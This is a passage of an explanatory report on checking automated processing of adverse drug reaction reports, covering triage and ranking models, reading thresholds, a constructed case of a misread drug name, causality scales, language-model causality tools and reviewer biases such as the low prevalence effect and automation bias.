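The team still favours highlighting uncertain passages to guide reviewers, but supports this with only one worked example. A reviewer who reads only the highlighted words would miss any error the model made confidently.

**Unfamiliar documents.** Before translation, another check converts each document into a set of numbers that represents its content, and treats the document as suspect if it is far from the nearest training reports. The researchers tested this on 80 case reports and 25 documents that did not belong, including 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. The AUC was 0.80, which is modest given that more than half of the documents that did not belong were encyclopedia articles. A genuine report with odd contents would probably be harder to pick out.

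How a system handles a document far from its training data matters as much as the distance score. The researchers suggest that the system could discard the document automatically or flag it for review. Discarding it automatically would be dangerous, because a handwritten letter in two languages may be just as far from the training data as a Wikipedia article. A person should look at the document first. Checking for distant documents also does not catch medical surprises that arrive in ordinary records, as the cisapride reports did.

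### Tests on current models

Google published mt5-xl in 2020, and a current model should make far fewer of these errors, but no one appears to have published a test of the same three checks on a model released in 2026. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a recent systematic review, counts only six studies on guardrails, documentation and similar support, and finds that they often explore how to build safer workflows rather than measure performance on one task. In *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, Glaser, Raghu and their GSK colleagues argue that custom prompts can reduce the manual work of screening the medical literature.

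Old test results, good or bad, may not apply to a new model. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, a study of rule-based checks on clinical language models, states that the risk left after checking depends on both the model and how an organisation deploys it, and that most safety tests cover one model in one mode of use. An organisation that changes its model should therefore repeat the tests of its guardrails. If the new model makes fewer errors, those tests will need more cases. When 60% of translations contain a drug error, 20 cases are enough to try out a check, but when one in 5,000 does, 20 cases will almost certainly contain none.

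### Use a second model as a checker

An organisation can find confident errors by running a second program on the same reports and having a person read those on which the two disagree. In the earlier example, the first program misses 50 of the 1,000 critical reports in a million. If the second also misses 5% of critical reports, and the two fail independently, it will miss only two or three of those 50 and flag the other 47 or so for a person to read. If the second program also has the same specificity, and its false alarms are independent too, staff would have to read about 19,600 false alarms that only it raised.

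The benefit of a second program depends on whether it fails independently of the first. If it also fails on 60% of the 50 reports that the first one missed, 30 stay hidden, and the agreement between the programs makes those 30 look safer than before.

Similar models can fail together for several reasons. If developers trained two models on the same labelled reports, both can learn the same mistakes from the labels. Two products built on one language model share its gaps in drug names and its way of translating. Running the same model again with a different prompt provides an even less independent check.

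Even different methods can share a weakness, as the trained program and the hand-written rules did in the name-redaction study. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* also cites work by Klang and colleagues, in which six language models carried out 1.2 million operations on health records and often failed to notice that patient identities did not match. This is a reason not to rely on one model as the only check on another, though it doesn't prove that the six failed on the same records.

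A checker is more useful if it relies on different evidence from the program it checks. If the program classifies seriousness from the narrative, the checker could compare the program's answers with laboratory values, the length of the hospital stay or the drugs the patient received. It would still miss errors in reports without these details.

### Predict which reports need clinical review

Lareb tried to replace part of its manual triage with a model that predicts which reports its assessors would discuss at a signal detection meeting. *Development of a multivariate prediction model to identify individual case safety reports* (Gosselt, Bazelmans and colleagues, 2022) used 30,424 reports from October 2017 to February 2021, excluding vaccine reports and reports sent by companies. Assessors had discussed 1,439 of them (4.7%).

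The researchers trained three types of model on 70% of the reports and tested them on the rest. The models used 19 structured facts about the patient, the drug and the reaction, but no free text. All three types performed equally well, with an AUC of 0.75 at best. The most useful facts included whether the product information already listed the reaction, whether the report was serious, whether a physician had sent it, and whether the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again. Models using only nine of the facts performed about as well as those using all 19.

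The model had an AUC of 0.75, but when the researchers required it to catch every report that had gone to a meeting, specificity fell to 5%, and precision was also 5%. Out of 1,000 reports, 47 would matter, and staff would have to read about 952 to see all 47. The model would save them 48 readings, or about four hours. Even then, a cut-off that misses none of about 430 important reports in a test could still miss up to 0.7% of later ones. Gosselt and colleagues concluded that the model needed more information, such as free text, before anyone put it into use.

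Lieber and colleagues added free text and changed the target to reports that assessors had marked as needing in-depth clinical review. These made up 18,236 (36.5%) of the 49,928 reports in their later set. The new model, which combined 100 decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.92. The researchers say the new target and the larger number of positive examples may explain part of the improvement, and conclude that language processing contributed little.

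The result is less impressive for routing because the length of the free text was one of the most important features, and this text included follow-up information, which assessors request more often for interesting cases. The model could therefore have relied on signs that an assessor had already found a case interesting, which would not exist when a report first arrives.

The published recall is also ambiguous. Lieber and colleagues report an accuracy of 84.8%, a precision of 89.3% and a recall of 86.4%. If the test reports had the same mix as the full set, these figures are consistent only if the recall refers to reports that did *not* need review. Recall for reports that did need review would then be about 82%, so the model would set aside nearly one in five of them. The researchers propose the model mainly for ranking reports, with assessors still reviewing them, but say a centre with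 too many reports could raise the cut-off and review only those most likely to need it. Assessors would then never see the reports the model had wrongly set aside.

Muñoz, Dal Pan and colleagues built a comparable model at the FDA to predict which reports would be useful to assessors (*Towards Automating Adverse Event Review*, 2020). Lieber and colleagues describe its performance as modest and say its strongest predictors were a designated medical event and recovery after stopping the drug.

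All these models learn from assessors' past choices. If assessors overlooked a report, it is labelled unimportant in the training data, and a model that sets aside similar reports is scored as correct. Testing on the same labels cannot reveal this error, but inspecting the model may give a hint. In *Explainability for NLP in Pharmacovigilance*, Dürlich, Bergman and colleagues took the features that four classifiers used to call Swedish reports serious and compared them with the regulatory criteria for seriousness. A similar comparison at Lareb would raise questions about body mass index, which ranked high in the second model for reasons its developers could not explain.

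### Rank by strength of evidence

The Uppsala centre's vigiRank ranks drug-event pairs instead of single reports. The ranking depends on whether people report the pair more often than expected, the numbers of recent reports, nearly complete reports and reports with a narrative, and how widely the reports are spread across countries. The program weights these factors and converts the total into a score between 0.011 and 0.34. A pair that is reported more often than expected but has none of the other features scores 0.023.

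*vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of the ranking in real use. In May 2014 the centre's staff started with the highest scores and worked down. They considered only new drugs and critical events, and only pairs with 30 or fewer reports, drawn from at least two countries. The comparison group came from 2009 to 2013, when the centre assessed similar pairs as soon as the lower limit of the information component rose above 0.

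| | vigiRank | Disproportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assessments | 194 | 1,592 |
| In-depth assessments | 18 | 215 |
| Signals | 6 | 19 |
| Initial assessments per signal | 32 | 84 |

Assessors using vigiRank therefore needed fewer than half as many initial assessments per signal. This is better evidence than most routing rules have, because experts confirmed the signals during normal work. But the result depends on six signals, and with five the difference would not have been statistically significant. The staff and the working method also changed between the two periods. Caster and colleagues think this mainly affected the choice of pairs for in-depth assessment, and they call for independent verification.

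The test measured only precision, so it is unknown how many signals were among the pairs that staff did not reach. The ranking favours complete reports from several countries, so a harm that first appears in two incomplete reports will start near the bottom. The test did not cover harms confined to a single country. It therefore makes sense to use vigiRank alongside a list of designated events, which can select a single poorly documented report if the event is coded correctly.

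### Derive a threshold for reading

A ranking puts reports in order, but staff still have to decide where to stop reading. According to the EMA's guideline, very low thresholds for statistical flags produce more flags than anyone can investigate, while high ones delay or prevent the discovery of adverse reactions. For single reports, a simple cost calculation gives a starting point, in line with the cost-sensitive targets that Norén and colleagues recommend.

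Let p be the probability that a set-aside report is a critical miss. Reading it costs c. A reviewer recognises a critical miss with probability r, the reviewer's recall, and each one recognised avoids a loss of L. The expected benefit of reading is p × r × L, so reading is worthwhile when:

p × r × L > c

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the threshold:

p > c / (r × L)

Suppose a careful reading costs €50, reviewers recognise 70% of critical misses, and a miss costs €500,000. Staff should then read any report whose probability of being a critical miss is above 50 / (0.7 × 500,000) = 1/7,000.

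In the million-report example, about one set-aside report in 19,600 was a miss. That rate is below the threshold, so reading all the set-aside reports would not be worthwhile. But if 20,000 of them carry a warning sign and contain 30 of the 50 misses, about one in 670 of those is a miss, and reading just that group may be worthwhile.

| Set-aside reports | Number | Misses | Rate | Cost of reading all | Expected saving |
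|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning sign | 20,000 | 30 | 1 in 667 | €1.0 million | €10.5 million |
| Without one | 959,070 | 20 | 1 in 48,000 | €48.0 million | €7.0 million |

Staff should read the first group in full and keep auditing a random sample of the second.

The conclusion depends on the cost assigned to a missed report. At €5 million, the threshold falls to one in 70,000 and staff should read both groups. Accounting alone cannot determine which figure is right. Some losses can be measured, such as hospital treatment or a late recall, but a death, a disabled child or the loss of public trust in a vaccine has no market price. The loss also depends on what the report would have led to. Another report of a known side effect may change nothing, but the third report of a new one may trigger a warning that protects everyone who has not yet taken the drug. If a vaccine harms one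 person in 5,000 and a million people receive it each month, delaying the warning by a month means 200 more injuries.

It is more honest to use the formula in reverse, to work out what cost per miss a policy implies. An organisation that leaves the 959,070 reports unread is acting as if a miss costs less than about €3.4 million (50 × 48,000 / 0.7). Managers and medical staff can then debate whether to accept that figure, and for which products. The EMA's guideline notes that statistical flags seem to become less precise the longer a medicine is on the market, and suggests that thresholds could vary with the medicine's time on the market.

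The formula should not be used for every report. It results in less reading wherever reading is expensive, so reports that need a translator would get less attention than reports in English, although the patients are equally important. A company also cannot use it to avoid a legal duty to process a serious case. Both kinds of report need a fixed rule, and the threshold can then be applied to the rest.

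Estimating p is harder, because few models give reliable probabilities as low as one in 7,000. To show that a group of reports has a miss rate below that, the organisation would need to check about 21,000 random reports from the group without finding a single miss. Training can also distort the scores. Gosselt and colleagues removed some of the unimportant reports from their training set, and Lieber and colleagues repeated important ones, which are both standard ways to help a model learn a rare class. But if half the training reports need review and only 4.7% of incoming ones do, a raw score of 50% means a real probability of about 4.7%. Developers who know the true share can correct for this, except in scores for kinds of report that the model has hardly seen.

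The rule can then lead to large losses, as an example with handwritten letters shows. Suppose the million reports include 200 letters, and the model estimates a one in 20,000 chance of a critical miss for each. Under the rule, nobody reads them. If the true rate is one in 50, the letters contain four misses on average, and leaving them unread saves €10,000 at an expected cost of €1.4 million.

A cautious organisation would apply the threshold to the upper bound on p instead of the model's estimate. Even if staff read all 200 letters and found no misses, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of 1.5%, or one in 67, so they should keep reading letters. They can manage this because there are few letters. If they divided the reports so finely that every report fell into a small group, they would have to read them all, so the organisation should define its groups in advance, using features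 with a plausible link to failure, such as format, language or route of arrival.

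## Read a report and find the error

A reviewer who is sent a report by a routing rule still has to notice what is wrong with it. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) lists what FDA reviewers weigh: the drug exposure, the time from exposure to event, the patient's other drugs and illnesses, and what happened when the patient stopped or restarted the drug. It adds that nobody has fully set out these elements and their effects on one another as an algorithm. A sensible approach is to start with the reporter's own words and establish the facts before considering the cause.

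### A constructed case

This case is invented, although the medicines are real. On 12 March a woman e-mails a national monitoring centre about her father:

1. "Dad is 58 and has had fits since his stroke."
2. "The specialist started him on Lamicil on 3 February, one 25 mg tablet a day, then two a day from the 17th."
3. "He still has his Epilim morning and night, same as last year."
4. "On the 22nd he had a sore throat and red eyes, and the GP gave him amoxicillin on the 23rd."
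5. "On the 24th he came out in a rash. Next day his skin was blistering and he couldn't swallow."
6. "On the 26th they stopped the Lamicil and the antibiotic, and the burns people kept him for eleven nights."
7. "He is home now and eating again."

The software produces a record with one drug, terbinafine, and one event, rash, which it classes as non-serious. Its summary is "A 58-year-old man developed a rash three weeks after starting terbinafine and recovered." Terbinafine (brand name Lamisil) treats fungal infections and can cause rashes, so the summary looks plausible.

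### Start with the source document

The reader should open the e-mail before the summary, because someone who has just read "rash after terbinafine" will easily take "Lamicil" for Lamisil. This is an example of automation bias. If the report arrived as a scan, a recording or a letter in another language, the source is the original, not the text that software made from it.

The reader then confirms the patient, the drug, the event and the reporter. The patient is a man of 58, and his daughter can answer questions. The drug is already in doubt, because the centre's dictionary has no medicine called Lamicil. An automatic validity check would still pass the record, because the drug field contains "terbinafine".

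Next comes the timeline, which the reader rebuilds from the e-mail and not from the date fields.

| Date | What happened | Day of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Starts "Lamicil", 25 mg a day | 1 |
| 17 February | Dose rises to 50 mg a day | 15 |
| 22 February | Sore throat and red eyes | 20 |
| 23 February | Starts amoxicillin | 21 |
| 24 February | Rash | 22 |
| 25 February | Blisters, cannot swallow | 23 |
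| 26 February | Stops "Lamicil" and amoxicillin | 24 |

The software took 24 February as the start of the illness. That date makes amoxicillin look like a possible cause, but the throat and eye symptoms began the day before the patient took it.

A date recorded as the first of the month may be a placeholder for an unknown day. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, drew 50 FDA reports with complete dates and found five in which every drug was recorded as starting after the event it was supposed to have caused. The day in those start dates was always "01", probably because the exact day was unknown.

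### Compare each field with the text

| Field | Software | Source line | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Terbinafine | 1 and 2 | Lamotrigine, to be confirmed |
| Reason for treatment | Blank | 1 | Seizures after a stroke |
| Other medicines | None | 3 and 4 | Valproate, amoxicillin |
| Event | Rash | 4 and 5 | Blistering rash, sore throat, red eyes, difficulty swallowing |
| Onset | 24 February | 4 | 22 February |
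| Serious | No | 6 | Yes, hospital stay |

"Lamicil" is one letter away from Lamisil, a brand of terbinafine, and two changes away from Lamictal, a brand of the epilepsy drug lamotrigine, so a program that picks the nearest name picks the wrong one. Line 2 shows the mistake, because terbinafine tablets usually contain 250 mg, while the lamotrigine dose often starts at 25 mg a day and doubles after two weeks. The seizures in line 1 are also consistent with lamotrigine.

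Line 6 shows the error in seriousness. The daughter never uses the word "hospital", but burns teams treat people who have lost skin, and eleven nights is a long stay.

The reader then looks for medicines the software left out. Epilim is valproate, which slows the removal of lamotrigine from the body, so patients who take both should start lamotrigine at 25 mg every *other* day. This man started at twice the recommended dose, which makes severe skin reactions more likely. The report may describe a prescribing or labelling error as well as a drug reaction.

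The story suggests Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin and the linings of the mouth and eyes blister and peel. The reader should not code that diagnosis yet, because nobody has reported it.

### Search for similar cases and ask for missing facts

The reader can look for other reports affected by the same software error, such as terbinafine reports with a 25 mg dose or with epilepsy as the reason for treatment. This is more useful here than searching for lamotrigine and skin reactions, which will find many reports because the link is well known. The hospital may also have reported the father's case, so the reader should check for a duplicate under either drug.

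If a harm is not already known, a handful of similar cases can be enough to act on. Ball and colleagues give the example of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, and progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a brain infection. Experts attributed the infection to the drug after only a few cases because the infection is rare, the drug could plausibly weaken the immune system, and the patients carried the virus responsible.

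The reader then writes to the daughter. A photograph of the box would show which drug her father took, since a pharmacy may really have given him Lamisil by mistake. The discharge letter would give the diagnosis and the results of any biopsy or tests for infection. Open questions such as "Which medicines did he take in February?" are safer than leading ones such as "Was it Lamictal?", which tend to prompt a yes and may miss another drug.

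### Judge the cause

*Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) describes two methods as frequently used. In the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and its Uppsala centre, the assessor weighs all the evidence together and then chooses one of six categories.

| WHO-UMC category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, no disease or other drug explains the event, it responded to stopping the drug, and it returned on re-exposure if that was necessary as proof |
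| Probable | The timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, and the patient improved as expected after stopping |
| Possible | The timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data before deciding |
| Unassessable | The information is inadequate or contradictory, and nobody can complete it |

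The Naranjo scale adds up points from ten questions. An unknown answer scores zero.

| Question | Yes | No | Lamotrigine in the constructed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there conclusive earlier reports? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2. Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve after stopping or an antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4. Did it return on re-exposure? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | −1 or +2 |
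| 6. Did it return on a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 7. Did a test find a toxic drug level? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. The father scores 3 or 6, depending on the answer to question 5. An assessor who accepts the software's onset date has to count amoxicillin as another possible cause and will call the case possible. One who has rebuilt the timeline can largely dismiss amoxicillin, but some infections also cause this syndrome and start with a sore throat. If tests rule out those infections, the case is probable. Until the discharge letter arrives, the most accurate WHO-UMC category is "conditional".

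Most reports to regulators cannot reach "definite" on the Naranjo scale, even if the drug caused the event. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) reports human scores for 1,562 drug-event pairs from FDA reports. Every pair scored zero on questions 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The other five questions can add up to only 7 points, and "definite" requires at least 9.

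### How far assessors agree

Mouton and colleagues gave 48 drug-event pairs from South African hospital admissions to four experienced assessors. For each pair, two assessors used the WHO-UMC categories and the other two used the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from the Naranjo scale.

| | WHO-UMC | Liverpool tool |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 34 of 48 (71%) | 22 of 48 (46%) |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.27 |

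Explicit questions don't guarantee high agreement, even though the flowchart's developers had reported it. Whichever method they used, one assessor leaned towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely". On the flowchart, the assessors disagreed about whether an underlying disease had caused the event. The odds that a clinician rated this as improbable were five times those for a pharmacist. Question 5 on the Naranjo scale requires much the same judgement.

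People agree even less on whether a drug harm is present at all. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, the same expert team reviewed the records of 25 patients twice, a year apart. Agreement between the team's two reviews had a kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.24 between different reviewers. In its second review, the team again found all ten harms originally found with a list of warning signs, but missed two of the 24 originally found by reading alone.

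Training helps reviewers agree. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to grade a few practice cases, and their agreement fell short of the target kappa of 0.50. After discussing their differences, the experts reached 0.64 on new practice cases and 0.76 on the 337 drug–event pairs in the main study. But experts who agree on an interpretation can all make the same mistakes if it is wrong.

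### When experts disagree about the right answer

Any test of a reader or a program needs a reference answer, and for causality that answer is expert opinion. Ha and colleagues used the majority vote of three experts and called in a fourth if all three differed. In the MARCA study, a senior expert reviewed a junior assessor's scores, and the two reconciled any differences.

The disagreement limits what a test score can mean. At the FDA, three adjudicators separated reports in which the drug was at least a possible cause from those in which its role was unlikely or impossible to assess. Ball and colleagues report that all three agreed on 61% of reports. In the other 39%, one was outvoted, so each adjudicator differed from the majority in 13% of reports on average. A program that matched the majority in 87% of reports would do about as well as a typical adjudicator, and a much higher score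 would not prove that it was better at finding causes.

Evaluators should keep every expert's vote and score software separately on unanimous and divided reports, because an answer that differs from a unanimous panel's is probably an error but may be a defensible opinion when the experts were split.

When assessors disagree, they should first find out what they disagree about. If it is a fact, such as the onset date, they can check the source or ask the reporter. If it is a judgement, they should record both grades and the reasons for them. A case of a rare harm should stay open when one assessor calls it probable and another unlikely, because averaging the grades would hide the disagreement, which is the reason to look further.

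### Record the change and escalate

For each correction, the reader records the old value, the new value, the source line, the reason, their name and the date. A reader might write, "Drug changed from terbinafine to lamotrigine. Line 2 gives 25 mg rising after two weeks, and line 1 gives fits. Photograph of box requested." The software's original answer should stay in the history because the centre needs it to count misses and the developers need it to find the fault.

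The reader should send the case to a medical assessor as soon as it is clear that there was a hospital stay, without waiting for the daughter's reply or a causality grade, because serious cases have shorter reporting deadlines. The reader also reports the possible dosing error to whoever handles medication errors, and the false drug match to the owner of the software.

Without these corrections, the report would have added one non-serious rash to terbinafine's count, and probably nobody would have looked at it again. The corrected report counts towards lamotrigine instead and also lists valproate. If the discharge letter confirms Stevens-Johnson syndrome, which is on the EMA's list of designated medical events, the new code will also bring the report to an assessor's attention. Someone can then ask whether other patients on valproate received the wrong starting dose of lamotrigine.

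### Software that helps with causality

Several tools now give the reader a provisional causality grade. In *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Ohta, Ota and Ohta (2026) found no existing review of such tools when they planned their own, so the evidence has to come from separate tests.

The Porto centre trained its Bayesian network on 593 complete reports from 2000 to 2012 and compared its grades with an expert's on 466 reports from 2014 and 1,041 from 2015. The network recognised over 80% of cases in the higher grades but did poorly on the lower ones. The median time to assessment was four days with the network and eight without it, a smaller reduction than the one from days to hours that Algarvio and colleagues claim.

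They also say that the network's errors were always conservative, with the network grading one level below the expert. But in their own figures, the expert agreed with only 71.4% of the network's "definitive" grades. Definitive is the top grade, so in the other cases the network must have rated the drug's role higher than the expert did.

In the worked example, a man developed hives on the day he took the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, and the network gave an 83% probability that the expert would say "probable". That figure predicts the expert's answer, not the chance that the drug caused the hives. The network can also repeat the expert's biases. Nobody has updated it since 2018, so it has not learned from the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, which brought many more reports from patients. A reader should trust its predictions least when the harm is unfamiliar.

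FDA researchers trained models on fairly small sets of reports that reviewers had graded for causality. The models did not perform well enough to run without an expert checking each prediction. Reviewers feared that a wrong "unassessable" label would hide an important report. They also objected that the models ignored outside medical knowledge and used features that no human reviewer would use. Even with the models, reviewers would have had to assess every report in a case series themselves.

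The same reviewers accepted a program that finds duplicates. After trying it for six months on their own cases, most said they were likely to keep using it. It compared mostly the same details they did, and they could verify each suggested pair quickly. One reviewer said it had found duplicates they would have missed. A tool that points to something reviewers can check in the source suits this work better than one that gives a conclusion.

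**MARCA** divides the work among four language-model agents that search the literature, check the drug label, classify the event as a measurable sign or a subjective symptom, and reason about the cause. Lopez and colleagues tested it on 215 FDA reports from early 2025, which contained the 1,562 drug-event pairs, against the consensus of their junior and senior assessors. A junior assessor read the agents' output and then scored each question, so the test measured the assessor and the agents together.

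Final grades matched in 79.4% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.59. Always answering "doubtful" would have matched in 56% of pairs. One report supplied 371 pairs, nearly a quarter of the total, so the result is less certain than it would be if the pairs were spread more evenly across reports.

Agreement was lowest on Question 5, with a kappa of 0.27. The MARCA-assisted score was lower than the experts' in 205 pairs and higher in 23, meaning that MARCA-assisted reviews attributed harm to other causes more often. Lopez and colleagues point out that this does not show who was right. For a new harm, though, attributing it too readily to other causes is the more dangerous mistake. Of the 685 pairs that the experts rated possible, the MARCA-assisted reviews rated 195 doubtful.

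The test provides little information about cases with strong evidence for a drug's role, because the experts graded only ten pairs "probable" and none "definite". MARCA-assisted scoring lowered four of the ten to "possible". Adding examples of earlier expert assessments appeared to improve the scores, but that comparison used 60 pairs chosen because the first scores had been wrong, and the examples came from the same set of reports.

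Ha and colleagues tested the general-purpose models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5, and smaller versions of both, on the 337 pairs, which came from 55 FDA reports. The best model agreed with the experts on 80% of pairs, while always answering "unlikely" would have scored 61%. It recognised only 28% of the "possible" pairs and called 41% of them "unlikely". Ha and colleagues suggest using such models for triage, with experts carefully reviewing the cases that the model calls "possible". Experts would then never see many of the cases that most need their review. The best model did well on "certain" pairs, but there were only five, all from reports that the researchers had added because their first sample contained none.

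Models may be more useful for checking which drug a report names as the main suspect. Jung and colleagues studied 45 reports that experts could assess. The recorded main suspect matched an expert choice in 78% of them, compared with 87% to 92% for language models' choices and 87% for pharmacy students'. The task was fairly easy, since experts had accepted more than one suspect in 28 of the reports and any of them counted as correct. Still, if a model disagreed with the record, a reader would have a reason to return to the source.

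MARCA and the models in both studies were given summaries built from coded database fields, without the reporter's original words. Given the record in the constructed case, they would have assessed whether terbinafine caused a rash, and could have found a drug label and published articles to support the conclusion that it did. A test of software for finding coding errors would have to supply the original e-mail together with the faulty record, and count how often the reader, with and without the software, notices "Lamicil" and the eleven nights.

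## Keep reviewers from missing rare errors

The father's case is easy to solve once somebody suspects that the record is wrong. But in routine work, a reviewer opens such an e-mail after hundreds that the software handled correctly, and two tendencies make her more likely to miss the error. People miss a target more often when it is rare (the low prevalence effect), and they tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong (automation bias). No one appears to have published measurements of either effect in pharmacovigilance staff, so the evidence comes from laboratories, airports and hospitals.

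### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed people cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs and asked whether a tool was among the objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one display in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They reported a tool in only 0.03% of the displays that had none.

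Wolfe and his co-authors were not sure that the same thing happened outside the laboratory. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this in the breast-screening service of an urban hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%. They may also have been readier to call something cancer in the later session because no patient was waiting for the result.

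In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers suggests that rarity may explain about half of the cancers missed in screening. He warns that his team chose the cases for the study, so the results do not measure the hospital's overall performance. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that professional screeners miss rare targets too, so training does not remove the problem.

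People miss the rarest targets most often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some kinds of critical report are also much rarer than others. A reviewer may see a critical report every half-hour but a swapped drug name only once a year.

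Researchers have proposed that people miss rare targets because they stop searching too early, answer "absent" out of habit, or let their attention drift. Rich, Kunar and colleagues (2008), in *Why do we miss rare targets?*, compared a slow search, in which people had to inspect the items, with an easy one, in which the target stood out at once. People missed rare targets in both, seemingly because they gave up too early in the slow search and answered "absent" out of habit in the easy one. Making them wait before answering removed the effect of rarity in the easy search but not in the slow one. Eye-tracking studies support the idea that people give up early. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects and answer "absent" faster when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets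 are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

People may also look at the target and reject it because they demand more evidence when they expect no targets. In signal detection theory, the amount of evidence they demand is their criterion, which is separate from their sensitivity, or how well they can tell targets from everything else. Suppose a reader's impression of danger averages 0 for ordinary reports and 3 for critical ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. She escalates every report that she rates above her criterion. Among 10,000 reports, 100 are critical.

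| Criterion | Critical reports missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 661 | 668 |
| 2.5 | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| 3.0 | 50 | 13 | 63 |

Her sensitivity is the same in every row. A reviewer who tries to make as few mistakes as possible will end up near the bottom row and miss half of the critical reports. An employer who rewards overall accuracy pushes reviewers toward the same result.

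*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, and its results fit this account. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved towards "absent" by a very large 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. The data did not show a smaller shift in professionals than in novices.

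The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data. About a third of the comparisons came from experiments that gave people feedback after every answer on whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in those experiments. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Drug-safety reviewers seldom learn whether a dismissal was correct, so experiments with this feedback could overstate the shift in their work. However, the shift grows as targets become rarer, and few studies tested prevalence below 1%.

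Almost all of this research concerns pictures, and reading a narrative is a different task. However, the effect also appears when people compare faces or classify cells and receive feedback, so it isn't limited to searching cluttered images. The 30% figure is best used to test how a review process would cope, not to predict how any particular team will perform.

### What a reader adds and what a reader removes

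If a program flags 95% of critical reports and the reviewer misses 30% of those, the two together find 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5%. In the million-report example, the program misses 50 critical reports and the reviewer misses another 285, but measuring only the program would still give a recall of 95%.

The loss depends heavily on the reader.

| Share of flagged critical reports that the reader misses | Recall of program and reader together |
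|---|---|
| 7% | 88.4% |
| 16% | 79.8% |
| 30% | 66.5% |

About 4.5% of the flagged reports in that example are critical, which is between the 10% and 1% conditions in the tool experiment. If drug-safety readers behaved like the people in that experiment, combined recall would be between the values in the last two rows.

When a person reads set-aside reports, her mistakes don't lower recall, and each critical report she recognises raises it. If she read all the set-aside reports in the example and missed 30% of the critical ones, she would find 35 of the 50 and raise recall from 95% to 98.5%. But only one in 19,600 of those reports is critical, which is far rarer than anything in the tool experiment. If she did no better than the game players did with their rarest items, she would find 13 or 14 of the 50.

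This strengthens the case for reading the set-aside reports that carry a warning sign, because a reader who occasionally finds something is more likely to notice the next one. The earlier cost calculation assumed that reviewers recognise 70% of critical misses. If they recognise 27%, the threshold for reading rises from one in 7,000 to one in 2,700. Reports with a warning sign, at one in 667, are still worth reading.

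### Automation bias

Trusting the software can lead a reader to make two kinds of error. She may act on a wrong answer, for example by accepting terbinafine as the drug, or fail to act because the software raised no alarm. For set-aside reports, this bias and the low prevalence effect reinforce each other, because the software's answer and the reader's experience both suggest there is nothing to find. For flagged reports, they have opposite effects, because the flag encourages her to look for a problem while the long run of false alarms encourages her to dismiss the flag.

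Recent experiments show that doctors follow bad advice from language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave them six written cases to diagnose. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received correct advice in every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three.

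Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The flawed set included three cases with correct advice, so the drop in the other three was probably about twice as large. The experiment was small and had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better on their own. But the flawed advice lowered their scores even though they had taken a course on AI.

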